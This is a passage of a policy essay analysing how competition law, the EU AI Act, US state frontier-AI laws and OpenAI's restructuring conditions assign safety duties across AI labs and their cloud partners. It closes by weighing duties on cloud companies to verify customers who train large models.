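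Amazon's deal fell outside the CMA's powers because Anthropic was still small in Britain. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It disclosed that Amazon may consult with Anthropic's managers, advise them, and raise concerns about significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic must tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, giving Amazon time to make a counteroffer.

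Google had similar consultation rights, set out in a side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors held the same or similar rights, and that Google had neither votes nor a board seat. The list of issues on which Google and Amazon may advise is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes model releases.

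These decisions are quickly becoming outdated. Anthropic's revenue now runs at about $68 billion a year, and the company would pass the turnover test if even 1% of that came from Britain. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were again investigating monopoly risks in AI by December 2026.

### What merger law leaves out

The CMA takes a company's "policy" to mean how it behaves in the market. If an investor could make a lab drop a safety test, this would interest the CMA only if it also affected how the lab competed. Safety comes up in the Microsoft decision when OpenAI says that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. That assurance calls for some caution, because OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence and later described Microsoft's power over five critical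 inputs. The CMA went on to examine investment, computing and intellectual property.

The inquiries may still have affected safety oversight indirectly, for instance by encouraging Microsoft to give up its observer seat at OpenAI. Competition authorities have no duty to consider such effects.

### Who answers for a model under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the "provider". The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that a developer that uploads its model to another company's online catalogue remains the provider. By the same reasoning, Anthropic, not Amazon, is the provider of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. The Act's rules for distributors cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose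 models.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". As Ansari notes, the Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and the physical machines it runs on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

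The cloud deals make two of these duties harder to meet. Anthropic has to secure machines in Amazon's and Google's buildings, so it depends on its contracts to make those companies cooperate. It must also report serious incidents, but AWS doesn't share customers' requests with it. If a Bedrock customer used Claude in a serious attack, AWS would probably know first, but Anthropic would have the duty to report it.

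#### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that retrains another company's model becomes a provider itself at the same threshold Microsoft uses in its own framework. The retraining must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model or, for a systemic-risk model whose original figure the company can't find out or estimate, more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

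Apple's work with Gemini illustrates how the rule might apply, though the numbers here are invented. If Google trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵.

- If Apple retrains it with 1 × 10²⁵, about 17% of the original, Google remains the provider of the model. Apple answers for Siri as a product.
- If Apple uses 2.5 × 10²⁵, about 42%, it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must then test that model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.
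- If Google keeps its figure secret and Apple can't estimate it, even 1 × 10²⁵ makes Apple the provider, because that is three times the fallback threshold.

Google could therefore spare Apple a set of legal duties by disclosing one number. This calculation is unnecessary for the models that Apple says it trained itself, because Apple is the provider of any large enough to count as general-purpose.

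The threshold measures how much computing a company uses to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. A company can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, far below the one-third threshold. It would then be responsible only for the product it built, and the original provider could truthfully say that it had tested a different version.

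A lab can also shift the duty to its partner. If the lab clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, but the partner still sells a product there that contains the model, then under the guidelines the partner counts as the model's provider.

#### What the lab must tell its partner

The original provider has to give documentation to companies that build its model into their own systems. The documentation should be enough for those companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must at least cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its size and design, the technical means of integrating it, and some information about the training data.

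That list does not include detailed safety test results, which go in the documentation that a provider of a systemic-risk model prepares for the Commission's AI Office. So Microsoft could put a model into Copilot without a legal right to see how it performed on tests for biological weapons, though a contract could give it one. A cloud company that only resells a model may have an even weaker claim, because the duty is owed mainly to companies that build the model into a system.

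### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI where Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its most extensive duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers summarised the New York law in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

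| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | A company that only sells another's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties require revenue over $500m | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500m | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Apparently no duties |
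| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Apparently no duties |

A cloud or device company can fall under these laws as a developer. Google does because of Gemini, and Microsoft or Amazon would if one of their own models were large enough. The company then has duties for its own models, but not for Claude or ChatGPT. Owning part of a lab doesn't change this, so OpenAI still holds the California duties for its models even though Microsoft owns 27% of it.

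Retraining rarely brings a company under the California law either, because the company must itself have used more than 10²⁶ calculations. In the Apple example, neither company's model would be covered, since the two training runs together total only 8.5 × 10²⁵. Apple could therefore be fully responsible for the model in the EU but have no frontier duties for it in California.

SB 53 affects partnerships indirectly in three ways. First, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Giving the model to another company to use counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If OpenAI gave Microsoft a model for a product months before its own launch, OpenAI would apparently have to publish the report when it gave Microsoft the model. A secret early test on the public would be much harder to reconcile with SB 53 than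 with any rule in force in 2022.

Second, large developers must describe how they prevent insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights, and must follow what they publish. The argument over whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders" under Anthropic's framework could therefore become a legal one. But a theft of weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, and only the developer has to report it. A cloud company that discovered a copy of the weights leaving its data centre would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

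The law's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on catastrophic risks at a frontier developer. A tester at a company that only hosts models would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law after reporting a danger in a partner's model, even though that tester might be the only person outside the lab who had seen it.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI faces one further set of rules, which came from its origins as a charity. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, on several conditions:

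- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings and see its information.
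- The nonprofit keeps its power over the company's directors, and the company must warn Delaware's attorney general before major changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release is stronger than anything in the EU or state laws described above, because the committee can act on its own judgment before any harm occurs. But the committee is not fully independent of the company. When the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Kolter told the Associated Press the following month that the committee's proceedings were confidential, and he would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

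The committee's power to halt a model affects partners differently depending on whether they already have it. If the committee halts a model before OpenAI delivers it, OpenAI can't supply it to Azure, Bedrock or ChatGPT's users. The same should hold for the custom models that OpenAI makes for Amazon.

The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies it controls, but not Microsoft. Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models in its own products, and no published term requires the committee to approve that use. If Microsoft already had a copy of a model when the committee ordered a halt, OpenAI would need a contractual right to stop Microsoft from launching it. The attorneys general could have asked for such a clause as a condition of the conversion, which Microsoft also had to approve, but nothing they announced shows that they did. The joint safety board was meant to close this gap in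 2021.

### Should cloud companies have to check their customers?

Lawmakers could instead place duties directly on computing providers. Ansari traces one version of this idea to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who argued that the US government should make these providers identify customers who develop advanced AI. Microsoft now supports a form of this proposal.

The federal government and California have each tried to impose duties on cloud companies whose customers train large AI models. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized its rule. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required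 operators of large computing clusters to identify customers training large models and be able to shut down their training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not include those duties.

Checking customers who train large models would probably cost little. If a chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a cloud company knows who has rented that many. Checking everyone who sends requests to a finished model would cost far more, which would favour the largest platforms.

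Privacy also depends on what the cloud company must examine. A record of people's questions to a model can reveal their illnesses and debts, whereas an order for 29,000 chips reveals a business plan. Ansari cites work finding that privacy law is already an obstacle to monitoring computing, and a bigger one when people are using a model. A duty limited to large training runs would avoid most of this problem.

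A rule for cloud customers would also miss many training runs. In Ansari's example, an ability normally takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, but a developer might reach it with 10²⁴ by letting the model make many attempts at each answer. On the same assumptions, the smaller run needs only about 290 chips, few enough for the developer to pass as an ordinary customer. The rule would not cover Google, which trains Gemini on its own machines, unless it applied to owners as well as renters.

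The strongest objection to a reporting duty is that it would give platforms power over their competitors. A company such as Amazon or Google would collect official information about when its competitors train models and how large those models are, and might have authority to stop a run it found suspicious. The FTC found that one platform already valued its partnership as a way to predict the industry's future computing needs. A reporting duty would give platforms similar insight into labs that had never agreed to share anything.

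Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring cloud companies to report to a government agency, barring the companies' commercial staff from the data, and letting only the agency decide whether to halt a run. Customers would need a quick appeal, because a small lab could lose its place in the market if it were mistakenly suspended for a week. As a narrower first step, lawmakers could require cloud companies to report serious misuse and stolen weights to the lab whose model is involved. These reports would give the cloud companies little new information about their rivals, and would give the labs facts they need to meet their existing duties.
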